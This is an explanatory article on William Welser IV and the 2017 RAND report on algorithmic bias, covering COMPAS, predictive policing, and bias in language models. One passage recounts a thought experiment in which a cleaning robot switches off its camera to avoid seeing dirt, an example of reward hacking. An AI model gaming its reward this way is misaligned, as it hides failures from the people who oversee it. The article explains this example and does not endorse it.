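# William Welser IV on Algorithmic Bias and "An Intelligence in Our Image"

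## Welser and the 2017 argument that algorithms inherit human bias

William (Bill) Welser IV is an American engineer and technology executive who has worked on military lasers, space debris, cryptography and artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 he directed the Engineering and Applied Sciences Department of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that advises on public policy. That year he and his colleague Osonde Osoba published *An Intelligence in Our Image*, a short report on the errors of automated decisions. They argued that computer systems that learn from records of human conduct pick up the biases in those records, and that people often miss this because a machine's decisions look impartial. Osoba is the first author, but the argument is credited to both because they signed the whole text jointly.

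Welser studied chemical engineering at the University of Virginia and then joined the US Air Force. He told The CEO Magazine that he worked there on a megawatt-class laser for a satellite and then on mounting a laser on the front of a Boeing 747, both for shooting down missiles. He left as a captain after seven years, with master's degrees in business and finance, and spent the next decade at RAND. In 2018 ReD Associates, a consultancy that applies the social sciences and humanities to business problems, announced that he was joining as a partner. His department at RAND had 350 research staff, according to that announcement, *Merging Human Insight With Technological Foresight*. He was chief technology officer of Nano from April 2019 to January 2020, according to The Org's career profile, *William (Bill) Welser IV*. The company was Nano Global, of Austin, Texas, according to Zonebourse's *William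 Welser*. In 2020 he co-founded Lotic.ai, which analyses people's spoken stories, and became its chief executive.

The 2017 report came out of RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security, whose advisory board funded it through donations. Its main text is 26 pages long, and most of it is a literature review. Osoba and Welser collected journalism, legal scholarship and computer science on automated decisions that had gone wrong, sorted the causes and proposed remedies. They also ran one simulation, of police deployment, but gathered no new data on any system in use. The report's conclusions therefore depend on the studies it cites and on how well Osoba and Welser reasoned from them.

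### Correct code and correct behaviour

An algorithm is a finite sequence of exact instructions that a computer or a person can carry out, a concept that the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made precise in the 1930s. A learning algorithm also adjusts its behaviour to data. Its designers choose an objective function, a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the number of wrong predictions, and the algorithm changes its internal settings until that quantity stops improving. When the system learns by trial and error, engineers call the objective a reward function. Osoba and Welser use "artificial agent" for any algorithm or AI system that makes or guides decisions. They add that "misbehaving" is only a metaphor when they apply it to such an agent, because people specify what it does and it has no morals of its own.

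A fixed procedure is easy to check. A tip calculator, for example, is correct if it multiplies the bill by the right percentage. A learning algorithm can pass that kind of check and still go wrong, because the programmer writes only the procedure for learning and the rest comes from the data. A program that learns to rank job applicants from a firm's past hiring may have no bugs and still rank women low because the firm did. Osoba and Welser observe that designers tend to worry about whether the code runs correctly, while lay users tend to worry about whether its results are acceptable. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that worked as designed and learned from Twitter users to make offensive statements.

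Algorithmic bias here means systematic error or disadvantage that an algorithm's results impose on some groups. It resembles the legal concept of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. The US Supreme Court applied that concept in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), ruling against employment tests that were unrelated to the job and disadvantaged Black applicants.

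Measuring such a disadvantage takes care. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and 300 of them reoffend. The base rate, or how common the outcome is in the group, is 30 per cent. If a risk tool labels 140 of the 700 who do not reoffend as high risk, its false positive rate is 20 per cent. Two groups can differ in either rate or both. An algorithm audit tests a system's results for this sort of error or unfairness, with or without access to the code. Disclosure only means telling people that an artificial agent made or shaped a decision, without explaining how the agent works.

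### The data diet

Osoba and Welser call the data that an algorithm learns from its "data diet". A hypothetical bank illustrates their central argument. Over many years, its loan officers approved 80 per cent of applicants from one group and 40 per cent from a second group whose members would have repaid just as reliably. An algorithm trained on records of those decisions to predict approval learns the gap between the groups. The bank then applies what the algorithm learned to every new applicant in the same way, so the gap persists even though no officer's mood or prejudice enters at that stage.

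Much of the report's argument depends on that last step. Consistency is a virtue in a decision procedure, and Osoba and Welser grant that it limits arbitrary judgement, but they deny that it amounts to objectivity. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, increases the danger. A customer might dispute an officer's hunch but accept a score because it looks like a measurement. Osoba and Welser also concede that human decisions are full of comparable biases, but they object that when a machine decides, nobody quite knows whom to hold to account.

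Osoba and Welser call the resulting problem the paradox of artificial agency. The more data there are, the less people can supervise what an agent learns from them, and the more autonomously it learns, the more human habits it will reproduce. A year later, in RAND's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Accountable to Humans* (2018), Osoba wrote, "We are creating intelligence in our own image. And that's not a compliment." He was disappointed because, as a teenager in Nigeria, he had tried to build an AI system and hoped for an intelligence of pure logic.

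The argument is sound for the bank as described, but it depends on what the algorithm learns to predict. If the bank trains it on repayment instead of approval, the algorithm does not directly learn the officers' prejudice. The bank has repayment records only for people who got loans, and if officers held the second group to a stricter standard, its successful applicants would repay better than average. The algorithm might then rate the group too highly. "Biased data lead to biased results" is still a fair rule of thumb, because the officers' conduct distorts the data, but the resulting bias need not favor the group the officers favored.

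Osoba and Welser also raise the difficulty of defining "ground truth", the correct answers against which engineers score a system. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but when a search engine completes people's queries, the "correct" suggestion depends partly on what a society finds acceptable. The system has to meet that standard as well as its own measure of performance. They note that the two aims usually conflict, because enforcing fairness can mean hiding informative variables.

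"An Intelligence in Our Image" gives no formula, but a simple one shows where the judgement enters. Let a system's score be its accuracy minus λ times the gap in error rates between two groups. Somebody has to choose the weight λ, because no amount of data about borrowers can determine the right value. Suppose model A is 90 per cent accurate with a gap of 10 points, and model B is 87 per cent accurate with a gap of 2. A scores higher at λ = 0.2 (88 against 86.6), but B scores higher at λ = 0.5 (86 against 85).

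Social norms are also fuzzy, a term Osoba and Welser take from the logic of sets without sharp boundaries. No single temperature separates "warm" from "not warm", and swearing is acceptable in some situations but not in others. People apply such norms by subjective judgement, and courts have been deciding the harder cases for centuries. A numerical system can imitate this judgement only if it is carefully designed, and Osoba and Welser doubt that computer scientists can design one alone.

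### Causes that need no prejudice

Several technical faults, including a shortage of data, can also produce unequal results. When an algorithm estimates a rate p from n people, its typical error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Osoba and Welser write loosely that error often varies in inverse proportion to sample size. For a simple rate like this, it falls with the square root of the sample size, so a group with a hundredth of the data has ten times the error. Suppose that 20 per cent of borrowers in every group default, and the bank refuses any group whose estimated rate is above 25 per cent.

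| Borrowers in the sample | Standard error | 95% margin around the true 20% | Chance of a false estimate above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | ±0.8 points | practically none |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points | under 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points | about 1 in 10 |

The smallest group has a one-in-ten chance of being excluded because of bad luck in the sample, even though its members are as reliable as anyone else. The sample could also make them look more reliable than they are. Members of the large group are not exposed to chance in this way.

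Collecting more data of the same kind will not fix the errors that cultural differences cause. Osoba and Welser cite the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's example of social media platforms that flagged accounts as fake because the holders' names did not follow Western conventions. A hypothetical filter might be right about 98 per cent of 9,500 conventional names and 60 per cent of 500 others. Its overall accuracy would be about 96 per cent, which looks excellent despite the errors in the smaller group. Doubling the data for both groups would not fix this, because fitting the majority would still raise overall accuracy the most.

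Deleting a sensitive column from the data often leaves some bias in place because other variables can act as proxies for it. A proxy is a recorded fact from which an algorithm can infer a hidden one, such as income from a ZIP code. Suppose the applicants to the bank with 80 and 40 per cent approval rates live in two ZIP codes of equal size, one 90 per cent first group and the other 90 per cent second group. Past approval was then 76 per cent in one area and 44 per cent in the other. An algorithm that scores people by ZIP code alone will give the first group an average of 72.8 per cent and the second 47.2. Deleting the column has shrunk the gap from 40 points to about 26. Each extra variable that differs between the groups, such as school or shopping habits, can widen the gap back toward 40 points. Osoba and Welser point out that regulators can ban the explicit use of race or gender far more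 easily than the use of a statistical guess at it.

Algorithms can also go wrong when their rewards are badly specified. Osoba and Welser cite a thought experiment about a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little dirt it sees. If the robot loses one point for each visible piece and thorough cleaning always misses one, cleaning earns −1 and switching off the camera earns 0. Engineers call this reward hacking. People do it too when they learn which irrelevant signals raise a credit score.

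Of these faults, only the proxy carries old prejudice into new decisions. The robot did not inherit its fault from anyone, and a bank that removes prejudice from its files will still misjudge a group it has hardly ever lent to, because the sample is too small. The report therefore covers more than the claim that "algorithms inherit human bias."

### A test on language

The claim that algorithms inherit human bias is easiest to test on language, because researchers can measure associations in both people and machines and compare them. Osoba and Welser relied on a draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by the computer scientists Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, which *Science* published in April 2017. The paper based its measure on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times people as they quickly sort words into paired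 categories. Most people are faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when "insect" does, and psychologists interpret the difference in speed as the strength of an association.

A machine has no comparable reaction time, so the team used word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a point in space, here with 300 coordinates, and places words used in similar contexts near each other. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) reports that the model, GloVe, had learned from 840 billion words of web text. The team measured closeness as the cosine of the angle between two words, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each word, they took its average closeness to a set of pleasant words and subtracted its average closeness to a set of unpleasant ones. If "rose" averaged 0.5 with the pleasant words and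 0.3 with the unpleasant ones, its score would be +0.2; if "wasp" averaged 0.3 and 0.4, its score would be −0.1. The team then compared sets of words and calculated how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

The machine reproduced the human pattern for flowers and insects. It also placed European names closer to pleasant words than African names were, a result that *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) singles out as one of the more problematic. Nobody had programmed these associations. A purely statistical procedure had found them in ordinary text, as the data-diet argument predicts.

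The study is good evidence that text carries such associations and that a standard method recovers them. It is weaker evidence for the word "necessarily" in the draft's title. One of the three researchers also wrote a CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, which called the result inevitable for AI trained on language. Osoba and Welser repeated "necessarily" in 2017. The study's published title rightly dropped the word, because a match between one kind of model and human test results cannot rule out that other training would produce a different result.

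Later work complicated the idea that algorithms simply copy human bias. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) set out a method for tracing the associations back to their sources in the training text. It also cites image-labelling models that showed more gender bias than their training data, so not all of their bias was copied from that data.

In psychology, "bias" can mean any stereotyped association, including the harmless preference for flowers, whereas Osoba and Welser worry about bias that puts people at a disadvantage. Embeddings can contain biased associations, but they do not themselves make the decisions, such as whom to hire, that cause this harm.

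### After models learned to give the right answers

Developers of current language models first train a base model to predict text, much of it from the web. They then tune it, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind the raters prefer. One aim of this tuning is to suppress prejudice. If it worked completely, the inherited bias described in the 2017 argument would be temporary.

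Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested whether it does. Their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gives the design in detail. They first confirmed that GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, passed the usual tests. When a question about people from different groups left out the information needed to answer it, the model correctly responded that the information was missing 98 per cent of the time.

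They then changed the task, giving a model two group labels and a shuffled list of words and telling it to write one of the labels after each word. The score is the share of words assigned to the first group that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the second group, minus 1. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect stereotype. In a typical answer about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities and arts, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. With "black" and "white" as the labels, GPT-4 assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", a score of 1.

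Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Race showed the strongest effect, followed by gender, health and religion, and larger models tended to show more stereotyping. Some of the racial effect may come from the colour words themselves, since "black" has negative uses in English unrelated to people. The association weakened but did not vanish when African names replaced the word, which partly supports this explanation.

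The team also tested whether the models showed bias when making decisions. A model wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive post. These effects were smaller and more variable than the word associations, and models refused to answer in about a fifth of the tests. The researchers had also designed the choices to bring out bias, by forcing a comparison between two people in a setting that did not look sensitive. The experiment shows that the tendency exists, but not how often it would decide a real application. The models, which date from 2023 and early 2024, are also now old.

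It also does not prove inheritance. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports the team's hypothesis that models share human bias because they learn from human text, but in the preprint Bai and colleagues explicitly decline to speculate about mechanisms based on their tests. Comparisons between stages of training provide more direct evidence. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the in-group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the tuned models did.

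That is roughly what we would expect if text supplies the bias and later training can remove some of it. It counts against the word "necessarily" in the 2016 draft, but a milder form of the data-diet argument still holds, in which bias is the default and developers have to work against it. The data diet also includes people's ratings of a model's answers. Bai and colleagues' findings suggest that these ratings influence the model more reliably on questions people think to ask than on questions they don't.

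A newer finding is harder to reconcile with the argument that algorithms inherit human bias. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025, revised July 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues studied models that make repeated choices and learn from the results. If a model's first hire from one group happens to do well in a job, the model goes back to that group for the same job, gathers little evidence about anyone else, and ends up sorting people by group even though the groups don't differ in ability. Telling the models to be fair changed little, but promising them a bonus for diverse hiring made them far less biased. Cleaner training text would not have prevented this kind of bias, because the model acquires it from the results of its own choices.

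## Evidence from real failures, court data and a policing simulation

Tests on language models can reveal a bias without showing that it has harmed anyone. For evidence of harm, Osoba and Welser turned to systems that people relied on. One of the oldest failures they describe, which did not involve prejudice, was in SABRE, a flight-booking system sponsored by American Airlines. SABRE always listed the airline's own flights on the first page of results, even when a competitor had a cheaper or more direct one, and travel agents rarely reached the second page. American's employees called the practice "screen science". After antitrust proceedings, the company had to make the system more transparent.

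The program that assigned new American doctors to hospitals had a subtler fault. It looked for "stable" matches, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. More than one stable match can exist. Suppose hospital X prefers Ann and hospital Y prefers Ben, while Ann prefers Y and Ben prefers X. If the hospitals make the offers, X gets Ann and Y gets Ben, so the hospitals get their first choices and the doctors their second. If the doctors make the offers, Ann gets Y and Ben gets X, so the doctors get their first choices instead. The program favoured the hospitals until the economist Alvin Roth changed it in the mid-1990s. It also favoured single doctors over married ones.

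The other two cases involve systems that learned from data. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that searching Google for names more common among Black Americans could bring up adverts for bail bonds or criminal-record checks. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had passed extensive tests in controlled settings before it went on Twitter in 2016. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) reports that users of the message board 4chan then coordinated to flood it with misogynistic and otherwise offensive tweets. Its account was on hold within a day.

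Only Sweeney's case fits the argument about inherited bias well. SABRE favoured its sponsor by design, and the residency match followed a rule about whose preferences came first. Tay did learn from its data, but pranksters had deliberately supplied the worst of it. Even Sweeney's evidence is ambiguous, because the adverts depend on both which searches advertisers pay for and what Google's system has learned from its users, and an outside test cannot easily separate the two.

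Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, overestimated flu cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame Google's own search suggestions. Google had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who were not ill, and the tool counted those searches as signs of illness.

Osoba and Welser chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases show that such harm can happen, but not how often. One of their examples is a predicted harm. A city used smartphone data to find potholes, and they write that uneven smartphone ownership "would have led to blind spots" in poorer areas. That prediction is reasonable, but they cite no count of the potholes the city missed.

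### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS is a risk score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe, now called Equivant, sold to the criminal justice system to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested it in Broward County, Florida, which used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

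The main comparison covers 7,214 people over two years. ProPublica counted a new arrest in that period as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as higher risk. The results for the two largest groups were as follows.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
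| False negative rate: share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were therefore almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and gender with similar criminal histories and the same later record. Osoba and Welser cite this work as a demonstration of systematic bias. They discuss it under sentencing and parole and call the people in it convicts, although ProPublica included only people the county had scored before trial.

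Northpointe replied that the score was equally accurate for both races because, among people labelled higher-risk, roughly the same share of each race reoffended, as the last row of the table shows. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* summarises this position. ProPublica reviewed the reply and stood by its findings.

The two sides used measures that matter to different people. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is the predictive value. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate.

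In September 2016, three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, criticised ProPublica's methods more broadly in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a good reason not to generalise from Broward County, but the county did use the scales on such defendants, so ProPublica was right to test them there. The criminologists' statistical objection is stronger, because ProPublica had a sample of more than 10,000 and still based its conclusion that the score worked differently for each race on a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

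Flores and colleagues then reanalysed 5,278 of the cases. If one picks a reoffender and a non-reoffender at random, COMPAS gives the reoffender the higher score about 70 per cent of the time among Black defendants and 69 per cent among white ones. Reoffending rates for Black and white defendants were also close within each risk category: 35 and 29 per cent for low risk, 56 and 53 for medium, and 75 and 73 for high. These results support Northpointe's claim, but they do not remove the gap ProPublica found. Flores and colleagues objected to counting medium scores as high risk, but when they counted only high scores, the false positive rates were 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones. Both rates fell, but the ratio between them grew from about two to nearly three.

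### Why the fairness measures conflict

The dispute has a mathematical cause. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the quantities in the table with one equation, where p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40 per cent of reoffenders. In the first group, the base rate of reoffending is 50 per cent. The tool catches 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Since they make up 60 per cent of the people it flags, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent. In the second group, the base rate is 40 per cent. The tool catches 240 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 others, or about 27 per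 cent. People who do not reoffend are therefore much more likely to be wrongly flagged if they are in the first group, even though no step treats that group more harshly.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the Broward gap comes from base rates. Across ProPublica's whole sample, the predictive value was 61 per cent and the false negative rate 37 per cent. If COMPAS had achieved those figures for both races, base rates of 51 and 39 per cent would have produced false positive rates of about 42 and 26 per cent. The actual rates were 45 and 23 per cent, so on this assumption base rates account for about three-quarters of the gap.

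Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions. A score of 30 per cent should mean a 30 per cent chance of reoffending in each group. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not reoffend. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof holds for any way of producing the scores, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

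Osoba and Welser leave this dispute out, although Flores's reanalysis and Kleinberg's proof both appeared in 2016. Including it would have changed what readers could conclude from the COMPAS example. The score is still biased by their definition, because it puts one group at a disadvantage. Chouldechova calculates the effect under a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a longer penalty. If the label added ten days in custody, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would be held about two days longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. But much of that disadvantage would remain even if the score had learned no prejudice from anyone. ProPublica also did not test how judges decide without a score, so its figures cannot show whether COMPAS made matters worse.

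Northpointe's defence also has a weakness, because an arrest is not the same as an offence. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 90 per cent of the reoffenders in a heavily patrolled group but 60 per cent in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 45 and 30 per cent. A score that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first group as riskier and pass Northpointe's test, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The seriousness of this problem depends on how much police records reflect police activity rather than crime.

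### Patrols that follow their own records

Osoba and Welser examined that question with a simulation. They modeled two groups with the same crime rate and a police force too small to detect every crime. A "vigilance" setting determined how much attention each group got, and therefore how likely the police were to find its crimes. After each round, the system raised its vigilance where past records suggested more crime or showed more enforcement. Over 20 rounds, the gap in enforcement between the two groups kept growing, and the records then seemed to justify it.

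"An Intelligence in Our Image" describes the learning rule in its policing simulation only in words, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows how much the results depend on that rule. Two districts each have 100 crimes per round, and the police detect a share of each district's crimes equal to its share of patrols. Patrols start at 55 to 45, so the police record 55 crimes in one district and 45 in the other. If they assign the next patrols in proportion to those records, the split stays at 55 to 45 indefinitely. If they instead move five percentage points of the patrols each round to the district with more recorded crime, the split reaches 80 to 20 after five rounds. The police then record four times as much crime in one district as in the other, although each still has 100 crimes per round.

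A simulation of this kind proves that a feedback loop is possible under a particular rule. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out more generally when such loops occur. They modelled the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

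When the districts' crime rates are equal, the split between them eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, and the system does not correct it towards an even split. If the urn starts with 55 balls of one colour and 45 of the other, the first colour's final share averages 55 per cent across runs and is typically within about five points of that.

Unequal crime rates make the outcome far more extreme. If an officer's chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the model ends up sending every patrol to the second. This happens because the gap compounds. In the simplified version, one district has 110 crimes and the other 100, patrols start out equal, and each round's patrols are assigned in proportion to the last round's records. The ratio between the districts grows by a tenth every round, and the split passes 90 to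 10 after 24 rounds. Osoba and Welser's warning therefore applies even to the proportional rule, which looks harmless when crime rates are equal, because a small real difference in crime can lead it to send every patrol to one district.

Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the police patrol, and in the model they weaken the loop without eliminating it. Ensign and colleagues also found that they could correct the loop by discarding a larger share of the officers' own discoveries in places they visit more. With the 55 to 45 split, the police would keep 45 per cent of the 55 records and 55 per cent of the 45, which leaves about 25 for each district. The correction assumes that officers on patrol discover crime in proportion to its true rate, so it may fail if they look harder or make arrests more readily in one district.

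### Oakland and Los Angeles

Lum and Isaac tested the idea on police records from Oakland, California. They compared drug arrests with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population with the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. They then ran the records through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. It would have sent police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

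The algorithm produced that result without feedback, by reproducing the pattern in the arrests, as the data-diet argument predicts. In a second test, Lum and Isaac assumed, without measuring it, that the police would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted steadily higher chances of crime in the same places. The estimate of drug use is also uncertain, because national survey figures may not fit Oakland exactly, but it would have to be very wrong to account for a 200-fold difference in arrests.

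The larger question is whether any police force used the software this way. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the Oakland study did not involve actual predictions. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol did not forecast drug crimes, because the police can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thus accepted the general point about arrest data but denied that it applied to its product.

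*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used evidence from real patrols. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the research was by PredPol's founders, who therefore had an interest in the result, but the trial had a strong design. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013, officers received a daily map of 20 small target areas. An algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, drew each map, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

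The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm drew the map and days when it did not. Total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in the third.

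These findings are compatible. Lum and Isaac used arrests for drug offences, which the police mostly discover themselves, whereas the Los Angeles algorithm used burglaries and thefts, which victims tend to report. Ensign's model predicts a weaker feedback loop when victims report the crimes. Brantingham and colleagues themselves warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

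The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts rather than with fair policing, so if the analysts' maps already led to biased arrests, an equally biased algorithm would have shown no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The daily switching makes the comparison fair, but it also makes feedback hard to detect. The same divisions used both maps, so a distortion that built up in the records over months could affect both and leave little difference between them.

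Outside researchers have had little chance to fill this gap because, The Markup reported, the companies have not released their raw data. A better test for feedback would keep whole districts on one method for years and compare patrols with a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Such a measure is hard to find, and Lum and Isaac had to estimate drug use from a national survey because no representative record of local crime existed.

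## The proposed remedies and the record of algorithm audits

In about four pages of their 2017 report, Osoba and Welser recommend a mix of technical and non-technical remedies, none of which they test. Engineers can apply statistical corrections or build algorithms that reason about causes. The public can learn to be a little more suspicious of algorithms. Companies can tell people when an algorithm has made a decision, and can hire a wider range of designers.

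### Correcting the numbers

The most concrete technical proposal is a test by the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues for whether an algorithm breaks US rules on disparate impact. It is based on the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for checking hiring procedures. An auditor divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. If an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and the procedure fails. The employer may still have acted lawfully, because it can defend a hiring test that measures what the job requires.

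The ratio also doesn't depend on sample size, since 6 of 10 and 4 of 10 give 0.67 as well. If every applicant had an even chance of selection, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time with groups of ten, but only about six times in a thousand with groups of a hundred.

Feldman's team also proposed a repair that alters the input data so that scores no longer indicate a person's group, while everyone keeps their rank within it. For example, if the best applicant in one group scores 90 on a test and the best in the other scores 80, a repair of this type could give both 85, then do the same for the second-best pair, and so on down the list. Simon DeDeo's method instead changes the algorithm's output so that it is statistically independent of race or another protected variable. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues would require an algorithm to treat similar people similarly,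 so someone must decide what counts as similar.

Osoba and Welser warn that these schemes often sacrifice some predictive power. In the hiring example, an employer who still wants 100 people could pass the four-fifths check by swapping five people, so that 55 come from the first group and 45 from the second. If the five people dropped each had a 70 per cent chance of doing well in the job and their replacements 60 per cent, the employer should expect 0.5 fewer good hires out of 100. Full independence would mean taking 50 from each group, which requires ten swaps and leads to a larger loss.

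Those losses are real only if the scores are equally accurate for both groups. If the test underrates the second group, as the loan officers in the hypothetical bank did, the same swaps could lead to better hires. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is another obstacle, which Osoba and Welser do not mention. It forbids US employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex.

### Causes, sceptics and designers

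A statistical correction changes outcomes without explaining them. Osoba and Welser therefore also want algorithms that can reason about causes, a longer-term project they associate with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such an algorithm could determine whether the bank would have refused an applicant if she had belonged to the other group and nothing else had been different. They call accurate causal explanations the most reliable audit trails.

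The difficulty is that changing an applicant's recorded race and nothing else will have no effect if the algorithm uses ZIP codes as a proxy for race. Changing her ZIP code too might reverse the decision, but then someone has to judge how much of the connection between race and address a bank may fairly use.

Osoba and Welser recommend enough informed scepticism among the public to weaken automation bias, without anyone having to learn how each algorithm works. They are hopeful because people on dating sites already question their matches, and because many people objected to SketchFactor, an app that used crowdsourced reports to score how "sketchy" a neighbourhood was. Neither example is very reassuring, because dating-site users meet their matches and SketchFactor's name made its purpose obvious, whereas a rejected job applicant never sees how a tool scored anyone else. Disclosure, an idea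 close to Welser's 2025 call for AI labels, at least lets her know that a tool was involved, so she can ask questions or complain. She still cannot know whether the tool treats her group worse than others.

The case for more diverse design teams is plausible but has just as little evidence behind it. Designers make many small choices, often with little experience of social policy. A team that includes people with unconventional names might notice sooner that a filter treats such names as fake. Osoba and Welser write only that diversity "could help", and they cite no study that measured the effect.

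### Why they prefer to audit results

Osoba and Welser consider three responses to unregulated algorithms: avoiding them, opening them to inspection, and auditing their outputs. They think avoidance is probably impossible, because people have few other ways to make sense of so much data. But even if people can't avoid algorithms altogether, they may be able to avoid them for particular decisions. A police force can do without crime forecasts, for example, and PredPol itself avoided forecasting drug crimes.

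Their doubts about opening the code are better founded. The public would have to understand the code, and a deep learning system can be too complex for even an expert with full access to interpret. Open code is still useful, and they acknowledge that it can make audits more thorough.

Osoba and Welser side with the internet researcher Christian Sandvig, who argued for audits. An auditor can ignore an artificial agent's inner workings and judge it by the fairness of its results, much as people judge one another by what they do. Osoba and Welser think this approach makes the most sense for policymakers and makes regulation "much easier".

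However, an auditor cannot tell from results alone what caused them. The 60 and 40 in the hiring example could come from a proxy for race or from a real difference in relevant experience, and an employer should respond differently to each. Totals can also hide discrimination. Suppose each group sends 50 applicants for an office job and 50 for a warehouse job. For the office, a tool picks 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second, and for the warehouse it does the reverse. The tool picks 60 of 100 applicants from each group, so the overall ratio is 1, but the ratio within each job is 0.5. Real audits seem to have a similar weakness. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. An auditor also has to choose a measure of fairness,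 and the COMPAS dispute showed that an algorithm can do well on one and badly on another.

### What the Supreme Court decided in McCleskey

Osoba and Welser support their argument for causal reasoning with *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a U.S. Supreme Court death-penalty case. In 1978 a Georgia court convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and sentenced him to death. He later challenged the sentence with a study in which David Baldus and colleagues had, in effect, audited the results of human decisions in more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases.

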